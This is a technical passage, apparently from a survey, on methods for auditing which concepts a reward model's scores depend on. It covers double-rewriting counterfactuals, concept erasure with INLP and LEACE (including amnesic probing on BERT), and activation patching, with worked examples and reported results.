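r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)).

Averaging over the n₀ responses that started without the concept gives the effect of adding it to responses like those, or ATU (the average effect on the untreated). Averaging over the n₁ responses that started with it gives the ATT (the average effect on the treated). The overall estimate weights the two by their numbers:

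ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

To see why the side effects cancel, think of a response as having three parts: the concept z, content c that rewriting preserves, and style s that rewriting may alter. RATE assumes that the score is a sum,

r = A(x, z, c) + B(x, s),

and that every rewrite replaces s with a fresh draw from a single distribution, whatever the response looked like before and whichever way the concept is changing. Let the first rewrite of a response without the concept have style s′ and the second have style s″. The difference between their scores is

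A(x, 1, c) − A(x, 0, c) + B(x, s′) − B(x, s″).

Since s′ and s″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the concept. Comparing the first rewrite with the original instead leaves B(x, s′) − B(x, s), the difference in score due to changing the original writer's style to the rewriter's. Under these assumptions, with bounded scores and independently sampled examples, RATE is unbiased and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

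The same derivation shows a weakness in tests that compare rewrites with originals, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did. Using three rewriters doesn't remove the effect of any polish that all three add. The two-way test by He and colleagues protects better against this, because polish that makes an addition look successful will tend to make the matching removal fail.

The next table shows ArmoRM's scores, averaged over eight answers that Reber and colleagues published from their study of length. The answers come from ELI5, a collection of questions and simple explanations from an internet forum.

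| Starting answers | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short | 0.109 | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long | 0.123 | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The naive estimate is 0.123 − 0.109, or 0.014. Using one rewrite gives an average effect of 0.019, and using two gives 0.002. The short answers gained 0.025 from being lengthened and shortened again, so most of their apparent gain from length came from the rewriting itself. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length, but rewriting twice is an easy way to check any rewriter. If the score changes a lot between the original and the second rewrite, comparisons with the original are unreliable.

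The correction can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Another published answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, scored 0.113 at first, 0.127 when lengthened and 0.138 when shortened again. The estimated effect of length is +0.013 when the lengthened answer is compared with the original, but −0.011 when it is compared with the answer that was rewritten twice.

### How the estimates compare

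Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could be fairly sure of the answer. They replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small network trained to judge whether a text is positive, so making a film review longer should have almost no effect on the output. They assembled 11 sets of about 9,150 reviews each, with an increasingly strong link between length and sentiment. In the first set, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. As the link grew stronger, the naive estimate of the effect of length became large, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

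A similar experiment used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each response for qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. As helpfulness became more correlated with complexity, the naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose, while RATE's estimate barely changed. This is weaker evidence than the DistilBERT result because the true effect is unknown here, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.

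The choice of method changed the conclusions about real reward models. The naive estimate overstated how much FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 favours long responses. The developers of a second model, OffsetBias, set out to fix several suspected biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate they removed that preference, but the new model penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little preference for length and no penalty for complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so cost is seldom a good reason to omit the second rewrite.

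Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting to test whether people share the reward model's preferences. They made 100 pairs for each of five concepts, scored them with four reward models and collected three human judgements per pair. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15 per cent for list formatting. Strong dependence on a concept is therefore not necessarily a fault. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the edited response scores higher, which ignores the size of the difference, so a reward model that always adds 0.01 for lists gets the same result as one that always adds 2.

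### Where the correction fails

Double rewriting removes only the side effects that are equally common in both directions. Suppose the rewriter's general polish raises the score by 0.02. Suppose it also inserts headings, which raise the score by 0.01, whenever it lengthens a response, and deletes them whenever it shortens one. RATE will remove the 0.02 but attribute the 0.01 to length. The politeness pairs, with their extra exclamation marks, may have the same problem, and more rewrites would not fix it.

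The assumption that the score is a sum can also fail. If length affects a reward model's score only in well-formatted text, RATE estimates the effect of length in text with the rewriter's formatting, which may differ from its effect in the original responses. The effect in rewritten text may be more relevant to an auditor who expects the reward model to score mostly machine-written text.

A more serious problem is that rewriting can lose information. One HelpSteer prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response lists five. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by cutting it to a single sentence with no songs, which lowered the score from 0.102 to 0.059. When asked to make that sentence helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier one that still had no songs and scored 0.068. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.043, while comparing the two rewrites gives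 0.009. Here the smaller estimate is the misleading one, because the second rewrite didn't restore the helpfulness that the first removed. Reber and colleagues note that their rewriter doesn't see the prompt, and that this could matter for a concept like helpfulness.

Other rewrites fail because the concept doesn't fit the text. In one example, GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The phrase "always the same size" ended up as "annoyingly the same size". Sometimes the rewriter doesn't make the requested edit. In another of the vowel samples, it corrected typing errors but changed "Up until" to "Until", which still begins with a vowel. A classifier can catch many such failures, but someone should also read a random sample of the pairs. Reber and colleagues treat this reading as part of writing the instructions. For concepts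 that no rewriter handles well, people can write the pairs themselves, as they did with restaurant reviews for an earlier benchmark, but this costs much more.

### Small averages and opposite effects

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B had no preference for lists on 512 prompts from a broad mixture, but a strong preference on 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks. An auditor who ran only the broad test would have missed this preference.

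Opposite effects can cancel even when one kind of prompt is rare. If lists add 0.9 to the score on a tenth of the prompts and subtract 0.1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, although the score depends on lists for every prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that averaging over users with different preferences can likewise mask what each group wants. The ATT and ATU can also differ, because removing a concept from responses that have it is not the reverse of adding it to responses that don't.

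Examining the individual score differences, and reporting the effect separately for kinds of prompt chosen in advance, can reveal opposite effects that cancel out in the mean. Rewriting also adds noise, so a wide spread in the differences does not prove that there are opposite effects. Rewriting the same response several times shows how much of the spread is noise.

### From text to activations

A well-made set of pairs can show that the score depends on something the edit changed, but not that the network represents this change as the concept the auditor had in mind. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found an example in prompts about events that never happened. Their search suggested that Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to responses with a short quotation attributed to a named official. They then tested invented details of any kind, which raised the score by 2.52 on average. The quotation may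 have raised the score because it was an invented detail, and an auditor who tested only quotations would have described the dependence too narrowly.

The pairs also do not show where in the network the dependence arises. An edit to the text can change the activations at every layer, and its effect can reach the score by any route. Even at the final layer, where the score changes by w·δ, the activation change δ includes the edit's side effects as well as any change in the concept, so the pairs do not show which part of δ carries the concept.

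The score difference between original and edited responses is still the best reference for tests that change activations directly. Suppose hedging lowers the score by 0.7 on average across a set of pairs. Removing the information about hedging from the activations should shrink that gap. If the gap stays at 0.7, the removal missed whatever the score uses. If it closes, but the gap between responses that differ only in correctness closes too, the removal took out too much.

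Conversely, if shifting the activations along a supposed hedging direction changes the score a lot, but adding and removing hedges in the text has no effect on any kind of prompt, the direction may represent some other concept, or the shift may have produced activations that no real response would. An auditor should compare the two tests pair by pair, on the same prompts, because an average of zero in the text test could come from large effects that cancel out.

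## Erasing a concept from the activations

Someone with access to a reward model's activations can remove the information about a concept from them, run the rest of the network and see whether the score changes. The edit counts as an erasure if a given class of probes, usually linear ones, can no longer predict the concept from the activations. Erasure needs labelled responses but no rewritten ones, so it works for concepts that are hard to change in a text. It is difficult to remove all of the concept and nothing else, and removing too little or too much can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the score depends on.

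### Projection, INLP and LEACE

The simplest eraser removes one direction. Given a concept direction v, it subtracts from each activation the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), v·h is 2.6 and v·v is 1, so h′ is (1.44, −1.08) and v·h′ is 0. A probe with weights v now gives the same reading for every input, but another linear probe may still decode the concept. In the earlier example, the final activation is (q + z, z), where q is quality and z is +1 for British spelling and −1 for American. The reward head is w = (2, 0), so the score is 2q + 2z. If q averages zero, is unrelated to spelling and varies widely enough, a trained probe ends up with weights (0, 1). Projecting out those weights leaves (q + z, 0). The score hasn't changed, and a new probe can still predict the spelling from the first number.

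Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out its weights and trains a new classifier on what remains. It continues until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label. Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with vectors u₁ to uₙ of length 1 the result is

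h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − … − (uₙ·h)uₙ.

In the spelling example, the second classifier has weights (1, 0), and removing that direction from the activations leaves (0, 0). INLP has then erased both the spelling and the quality.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the series of classifiers with a single projection that removes the difference-of-means direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that one projection is enough for a concept with two classes. A linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as logistic loss, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Projecting out the difference of means makes the two averages equal. In the example, the difference is (2, 2), and projecting it out leaves (q/2, −q/2), with a score of q. Spelling no longer affects the score,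 but the weight on quality has halved.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) avoids that loss. Of all the edits that multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant and make the class averages equal, it picks the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean activation μ.
2. Multiply by a matrix W that makes the numbers in the activation uncorrelated and gives them equal variance (whitening).
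3. Project onto the directions that covary with the concept. Call this projection P.
4. Reverse the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original activation.

In one line,

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

When the concept is a single number z, this simplifies to

h′ = h − c · β·(h − μ) / (β·c),

where c is the covariance of each entry of h with z, and β holds the weights of the best least-squares prediction of z from h. In the example c is (1, 1) and β is (0, 1), so h′ is (q, 0). The spelling has gone, and the score is 2q.

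| Eraser | Activation afterwards | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | (q + z, z) | 2q + 2z |
| Projecting out one probe's weights | (q + z, 0) | 2q + 2z |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Projecting out the difference of means | (q/2, −q/2) | q |
| LEACE | (q, 0) | 2q |

The LEACE formula also works for a quantity such as word count. Erasure then means that no linear regression on the activations can predict the count better than always guessing its mean.

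### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which linguistic properties affect the predictions of BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They erased one property at a time from the final activations, passed the result to the word-prediction step and counted the correct predictions. In their main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so the unedited model was right about 94 per cent of the time.

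| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
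| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A linear probe was 85.1 per cent accurate at detecting whether a word starts a phrase, but erasing that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. Erasing the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 per cent. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was within 0.1 of zero, but six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

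Any damage to an activation can spoil a prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed as many random directions as INLP had. For the coarse part of speech, accuracy was 89.65 per cent after the random removal and 61.92 per cent after INLP, so most of INLP's effect came from which directions it removed, not how many. The comparison is much less informative for syntactic dependency, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

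Erasure can also remove information that correlates with the target. To check, the researchers appended the true label to each erased activation, as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for the damage. Retraining with the label adds three to four points even without erasure, so full recovery means reaching 97 or 98 per cent, rather than the original 94. Accuracy recovers to 97.26 per cent for coarse part of speech but only to 73.78 per cent for syntactic dependency, which suggests that INLP removed a good deal besides dependency.

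The earlier result for phrase boundaries applies to visible words. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context, erasing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.27 per cent. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the result for visible words.

The effect also varied widely between kinds of word, which the averages don't show. When the word was hidden, erasing the coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent.

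### The result depends on the eraser

A property with 12 classes needs at most 12 projections along differences of means, but INLP removed 264 directions to erase the coarse part of speech. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the BERT tests with erasers that remove fewer directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.12.

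| Eraser | Syntactic dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Differences of means | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

In this rerun, random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so by the test's rule INLP provided no evidence that BERT uses those two. The other two erasers did more damage than their random controls every time, and restoring the label brought accuracy back to almost 97 per cent in each case. These results still support the claim that BERT's word prediction depends on these properties, but the size of the effect varied between the two experiments and between erasers. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32.2 points in the original experiment. In the rerun, it lowered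 accuracy by 21.2 points with INLP, 7.3 with differences of means and 3.9 with LEACE.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with differences of means, which take less computation, and using LEACE if the controls cast doubt on the results. With differences of means, a few extreme activations can skew a class average and therefore the projection. The researchers didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

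### Measuring a change in reward

A reward model's score has no correct value to check it against, so whoever runs the test must choose how to compare scores before and after erasure. Two useful measures are how often erasure reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt and how much it shrinks the score gap between matched pairs. The average score is unsuitable because LEACE preserves the mean activation, which at the final layer keeps the mean score exactly the same, however much individual scores change.

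The data used to fit the eraser also matter. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be unpredictable across a whole set of biographies and still predictable among the nurses. For a reward model, the corresponding group is the set of responses to one prompt. Only score differences within a prompt are meaningful, so it makes sense to fit the eraser to differences in activations between two responses to the same prompt, and to check it with new probes on prompts not used in the fitting.

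Both BERT controls also apply here. To restore the label, the tester adds a term kz to the score computed after erasure and fits k to the preference data. The random control, however, is too easy to beat when the eraser removes only one direction from an activation with thousands of numbers. A random direction carries very little of the variation in the activations, so removing it would rarely change a score by much. A fairer control removes a direction that carries about as much variation as the concept's direction, such as the direction of another concept known not to affect the score.

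At the final activation, erasing a concept from every input is the same as editing the reward head once. Fein and colleagues project differences of means out of deployed reward models at this layer, while Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change w itself:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C,

where C is the covariance of the activation with a learned measure of the attribute and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, this gives the same scores as projecting C out of the activations. They tried it on five reward models and three benchmarks of pairs in which surface features can mislead. Editing along C raised average accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points. Editing along the vector that their auxiliary network used to represent the attribute raised it by less than one point on each.

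LEACE has an equally simple effect on a linear score. If ẑ is the least-squares prediction of the concept from the activation, then

r′ = r − [Cov(r, z) / Var(ẑ)] (ẑ − mean of ẑ).

When LEACE is applied at the final layer, the new score is what remains of the original score after regressing it on the predicted concept. Erasure changes scores exactly when the score and the concept are correlated in the fitting data. A LEACE test at this layer, fitted to ordinary responses, therefore adds no information beyond that correlation.

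### When an unused concept looks used

Suppose the final activation is (q, l), where quality q and length l each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The reward is r = q, so it ignores length. Setting the l coordinate to zero correctly leaves every score unchanged.

The difference of means between long and short responses is proportional to (0.6, 1), because longer responses also tend to be better. Projecting it out gives

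r′ = q − 0.6(0.6q + l)/1.36 = 0.735q − 0.441l.

LEACE subtracts l times (0.6, 1) and gives r′ = q − 0.6l. A response with q = 1 and l = 2 originally scores 1.0, and one with q = 0.5 and l = 0 scores 0.5. After LEACE they score −0.2 and 0.5, so their order reverses. If q and l are jointly normal, about one random pair in five changes order, and the tester would conclude that the reward model uses length.

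A better linear eraser can't fix this, because any combination of q and l that is uncorrelated with l must be a multiple of q − 0.6l. The projection's result, for example, is 0.735 times LEACE's. Setting l to zero gave the right answer, but it didn't erase length, since a probe can still predict length from q. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces an eraser called SPLICE that also preserves the activation's covariance with a chosen label. With quality as the label, SPLICE gives 1.56q − 0.94l in this example, which ranks responses in the same order as LEACE's result. In larger activations, SPLICE can do less damage than LEACE to a frozen model, but it still has to remove the score's correlation with length.

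The same conflict arises with non-linear erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) varied how strongly one of several hidden quantities depended on the concept. Its erasure method left the independent quantities almost perfectly recoverable but removed more of the dependent one as the dependence grew.

The controls do not reveal the mistake either. Removing a random direction from a large activation would hardly change r, so the concept's direction would look special by comparison. Restoring the label recovers the score exactly, because adding 0.6l to q − 0.6l gives q. This recovery shows that knowing the length is enough to repair the damage, which is true even when the damage came from subtracting length from a score that never depended on it.

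Here the erasure makes the reward model worse instead of repairing it, because it introduces a penalty on length. Before LEACE, a response with q = 1 scored 1.0 at any length. After LEACE, it scores 1.0 at average length and 0.4 at one standard deviation longer.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that INLP mixes a concept's features with those of the main task in trained networks. They proved that a probe can put weight on the task features even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the task features also separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin between the classes. INLP then projects out a direction that combines both kinds of feature, which leaves them mixed in the remaining activations.

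To test this, they built classifiers that did not use the concept, by training each one only on examples where the concept had the same value. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should not have affected that classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. In an artificial task where the concept and task labels agreed on 80 per cent of examples, they also considered stopping INLP as soon as accuracy dropped. Changing the concept in the text then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than before any erasure.

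Anyone planning an erasure test can run the same check on a reward model by training a new reward head, initialized at zero, only on pairs whose two responses have the same length. Length can't help the head predict which response in such a pair is preferred, so any change in its scores after length is erased indicates how large a false positive to expect from the real head.

One can also fit the eraser to data without the correlation. If long and short responses are equally good, c is (0, 1) in the example, LEACE removes only the l coordinate, and r stays at q. Building such a dataset requires measuring quality and every other property that correlates with length. Matched pairs that differ only in length remove the correlation without those measurements, but at the final layer, an eraser fitted to them only recovers the average score difference that the text test has already measured.

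Even a successful repair is weak evidence that a reward model relied on the concept. On one benchmark, made up of pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference, Liu and colleagues' combined edits raised average accuracy from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent. The original accuracy was well below chance, which shows that the scores were correlated with style on those pairs. But a new penalty on style would raise accuracy on such pairs whether or not the original scores rewarded style, so the improvement alone can't establish what the reward models had been using.

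### When a used concept looks unused

Suppose a network holds two copies of the same concept, a and b, and the reward is max(a, b). A feed-forward step can compute this, since max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0). When the concept is present, both copies are 2, so the reward is 2. Setting either copy to zero leaves the reward at 2, so either test alone would suggest that the concept doesn't matter, but erasing both copies takes the reward from 2 to 0.

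An eraser fitted to an activation that contains both copies would remove both, because both covary with the concept. But it would miss a copy in an activation it isn't applied to. Length, for example, might be readable at the last token and at several earlier ones, and a later attention step can read it from any of them. When Elazar and colleagues erased properties from BERT's intermediate layers, they didn't edit the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so information held there remained available. A null result from erasing the concept at one token is therefore much weaker evidence than a null result from erasing it at every token of the layer.

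A linear eraser can also leave behind information that later layers can use. In the earlier example of matching tones, matching and clashing pairs have the same average activation, so LEACE removes nothing, but a later feed-forward step can still compute the match. Ravfogel and colleagues found that much information of this kind remained in word vectors after INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

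Remnants like these can't directly affect a linear reward head, but remnants in any earlier layer can still affect the score. Belrose and colleagues note that non-linear erasers based on one family of functions have failed to block probes from other families. They suspect that no general method can block every non-linear probe without wrecking the activations.

Even the guarantee against linear probes is limited, because a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance when their averages are equal (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Suppose that, along some direction, responses without the concept are all at 0, while nine in ten responses with it are at −1 and the rest are at 9. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.1, or 0.9 with the sign reversed. Testers should therefore check an erasure with AUC as well as accuracy, and with a small non-linear probe if any non-linear steps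 follow the erasure.

### Choosing the layer

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from BERT one layer at a time and probed the layers that followed. When the word was visible to the model, erasure in any of the first seven layers reduced the probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasure in higher layers. If an early erasure leaves the score unchanged, that may only mean the network recovered the concept from other tokens or from non-linear traces the eraser left. Probing the later layers after the edit shows whether this has happened.

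The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions at each layer and LEACE removed 17, so INLP's peak at layer 6 probably reflects general damage.

To stop later layers from rebuilding the concept, Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. Erasing at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they applied each eraser and recomputed the activations before fitting the next one. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where higher is worse. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, scrubbing part of speech with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An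 eraser that uses an orthogonal projection, as the difference of means does, raised it to 3.24. In some models, repeated LEACE edits made the activations grow without limit, and the researchers had to blend in the orthogonal projection to keep them stable.

In a reward model, erasing a concept at a single middle layer helps show where the score comes to depend on it, while scrubbing gives stronger evidence that the score doesn't use it. Both methods can also erase information about correlated concepts. If better answers tend to be longer, scrubbing length will remove some information about quality at every layer where it is applied.

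### Concepts with no neutral value

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models through concepts, uses LEACE to estimate how much a concept affects a prediction, but only in a disease-detection task, where a symptom can be absent. Its other tasks involve concepts such as gender and occupation, where removing one value leaves no obvious alternative. The same is true of length and tone in a reward model, since every response has some length and some tone. An activation with its length information erased may be unlike that of any real response, and this difference may itself affect what the rest of the network computes.

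Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a concept with changing its value. The concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, at BERT's final layer. They used a separately trained probe to score how complete each edit was. For removal, completeness is 1 if the probe afterwards gives singular and plural equal probability, and 0 if it gives all the probability to one of them. INLP scored 0.33, which is about the score for a probe that still gives one answer a probability of 83 per cent. AlterRep, a related method, uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation across to the opposite value. It scored 1.00 and disturbed an unrelated property only slightly more than INLP did.

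Some of INLP's low score may come from the measuring probe, which was not trained on erased activations and could have responded to them unpredictably. The study also predates the reruns with better erasers and did not include LEACE. But every English subject is singular or plural, so the removal test compares BERT's behaviour with a case that never occurs, while changing singular to plural compares two cases that both occur in real sentences.

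## Swapping activations between responses and adding concept directions

Erasing a concept can leave an activation unlike that of any real response. Activation patching instead replaces part of one response's activation with the same part from another response, so the inserted values at least come from a real input. If the two responses differ only in hedging and the swap changes the score, the later layers probably use information about hedging from that part. Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activation, so it needs only one response. Both tests can produce score changes that never occur when the reward model processes ordinary text.

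### What each direction of a swap tests

Suppose a plain answer scores 2.1 and a hedged version of it scores 1.4. The researcher first scores both responses normally and saves the activations of one of them, the source. In a further run on the other response, the target, the researcher overwrites a chosen part of its activation with the saved values and lets the remaining layers compute from there. A convenient measure is the share of the score gap that the swap transfers,

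(r(patched) − r(target)) / (r(source) − r(target)),

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the target ends up with the source's score.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting the hedged answer's values into the plain answer tests whether the plain values are necessary for the high score, while the reverse swap tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Suppose two attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) each detect that an answer is unhedged, and the reward model gives such answers a bonus of 0.7. The effect of swapping one head's values depends on how the model combines the two heads.

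| | One head's output moves from hedged to plain | One head's output moves from plain to hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **The bonus requires both heads** | Score falls from 2.1 to 1.4 | Score stays at 1.4 |
| **Either head is enough for the bonus** | Score stays at 2.1 | Score rises from 1.4 to 2.1 |

A researcher who ran only one direction would miss both heads in one of the two cases.

A swap that restores the score doesn't show where the network computes the concept, because the saved values depend on all the earlier layers. In the extreme case, replacing the whole final activation at the last token always gives the target the source's score, since the reward head has no other input.

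Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures that are roughly linear in the network's internal sums, because many components may each contribute a little. The reward score is closer to this than a count of how often the preferred response changes. But damage can change the scores in the same way as a real transfer. If any disruption pushes scores towards a middling value, it will lower the plain answer's score and raise the hedged answer's. A useful control is to swap the same part between two responses that differ only in something irrelevant, because damage would probably change those scores too.

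### Choosing the pair

A swap can only test what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian translation helps locate where it handles the language.

The chosen and rejected responses in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in content, length and tone. Swapping activations between them can locate whatever separates their scores, but it can't attribute the difference to one concept. Matched pairs from a text-editing test are much better for this because they can differ by a single word, as in "The capital is certainly Canberra" and "The capital is probably Canberra".

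They also have the same number of words, because a swap normally copies values position by position. Inserting "I'm not entirely sure" at the start of an answer shifts every later word, so the twelfth token is a different word in each response. A swap at that position would mix up the words as well as the hedging. The simplest fix is to give both responses the same number of tokens, adding a neutral phrase to one if necessary. This is impossible when the concept is length, but a researcher can instead swap only at the last token, or between positions matched by hand. The prompt's tokens don't need matching, because a token's activation in these models depends only on the text up to that point and is therefore the same in both runs.

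Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts to find the relevant parts of a network, and a wide range of inputs to confirm what those parts do. For hedging, that would mean starting with one-word changes and then trying other phrases, positions and kinds of question.

### Swapping components in two reward models

In April 2026, Nadaf compared two ways of ranking the components of the Skywork and ArmoRM reward models. Each model has 32 attention steps and 32 feed-forward steps. The first ranking compared a component's linear contribution between the preferred and rejected responses. This contribution is the dot product of w with the vector the component adds at the last token. The second ranking used the change in score when Nadaf replaced the component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response.

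Contributions were poor predictors of the effects of swaps. Across the 64 components, the rank correlations between the two were mostly negative or close to zero.

| | Helpfulness pair | Correctness pair | Safety pair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the feed-forward steps of the last three layers had the largest contributions, with 5.60 from the last layer and 1.90 and 0.91 from the two before it. Swapping activations had the largest effects at the feed-forward steps of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention step (6.09). Swapping the late feed-forward steps had almost no effect.

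Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other paths make up for a change in a late layer. This can't explain the result for the last feed-forward step, because no layer follows it. Its output goes straight into the final activation, so replacing it at the last token should change w·h by exactly the difference in its contributions, 5.60. (The model rescales the activation before the reward head, which could alter this figure but is unlikely to cancel it.)

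A more likely explanation is that the swap did not match up the last tokens of the two responses. The library cuts the rejected response's activations to the length of the preferred response and copies them by position. If the rejected response was shorter, the last token of the preferred response kept its own values, so a swap in the final layer could not affect the score. If the rejected response was longer, that last token received values from the middle of the rejected response.

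The large early effects also look more like disruption than a transfer of quality. Skywork's average score gap on helpfulness pairs was 6.4, but one early swap moved the score by more than 30. The first feed-forward step mostly processes individual words, so copying its output between unrelated responses would attach the wrong word's information to many positions.

The correlations also come from a single pair for each dimension. Swapping all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, while computing the contributions took about ten seconds. ArmoRM scores 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt, but Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions as w, so the contributions only approximate the model's real score.

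The study gives good reason not to report a linear contribution as a causal effect, but its negative correlations may partly reflect how the swaps aligned the responses. It also compares components rather than concepts, since even a perfectly aligned swap of a feed-forward step would transfer everything in its output that differs between the two responses.

### Swapping only the concept

To isolate a concept, the swap has to be restricted to the directions that represent it. For a single direction v of length 1, the target's activation changes from h(t) to

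h′ = h(t) + (v·h(s) − v·h(t)) v,

where h(s) is the source's activation. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. For several directions, a projection P onto the space they span replaces the single direction:

h′ = h(t) + P(h(s) − h(t)).

This space is called a subspace, and swapping the rest of the activation instead provides a control.

Some concepts need more than one direction. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) swaps activations between runs of language models that learn a relation from examples in the prompt. Swapping the full activation closed 98.1 per cent of the accuracy gap between runs with and without the relevant information, and swapping 73 of its 4,096 dimensions closed 78.8 per cent.

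A null result from a single direction is weak evidence that a model does not use a concept. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) swaps activations between versions of a language model from before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing one direction in the trained model with values from the original removed 22 per cent of the accuracy gain, less than replacing eight directions did. The main control, which the researchers chose before they saw the test results, was another subspace found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Replacing the subspace under study lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than replacing the control.

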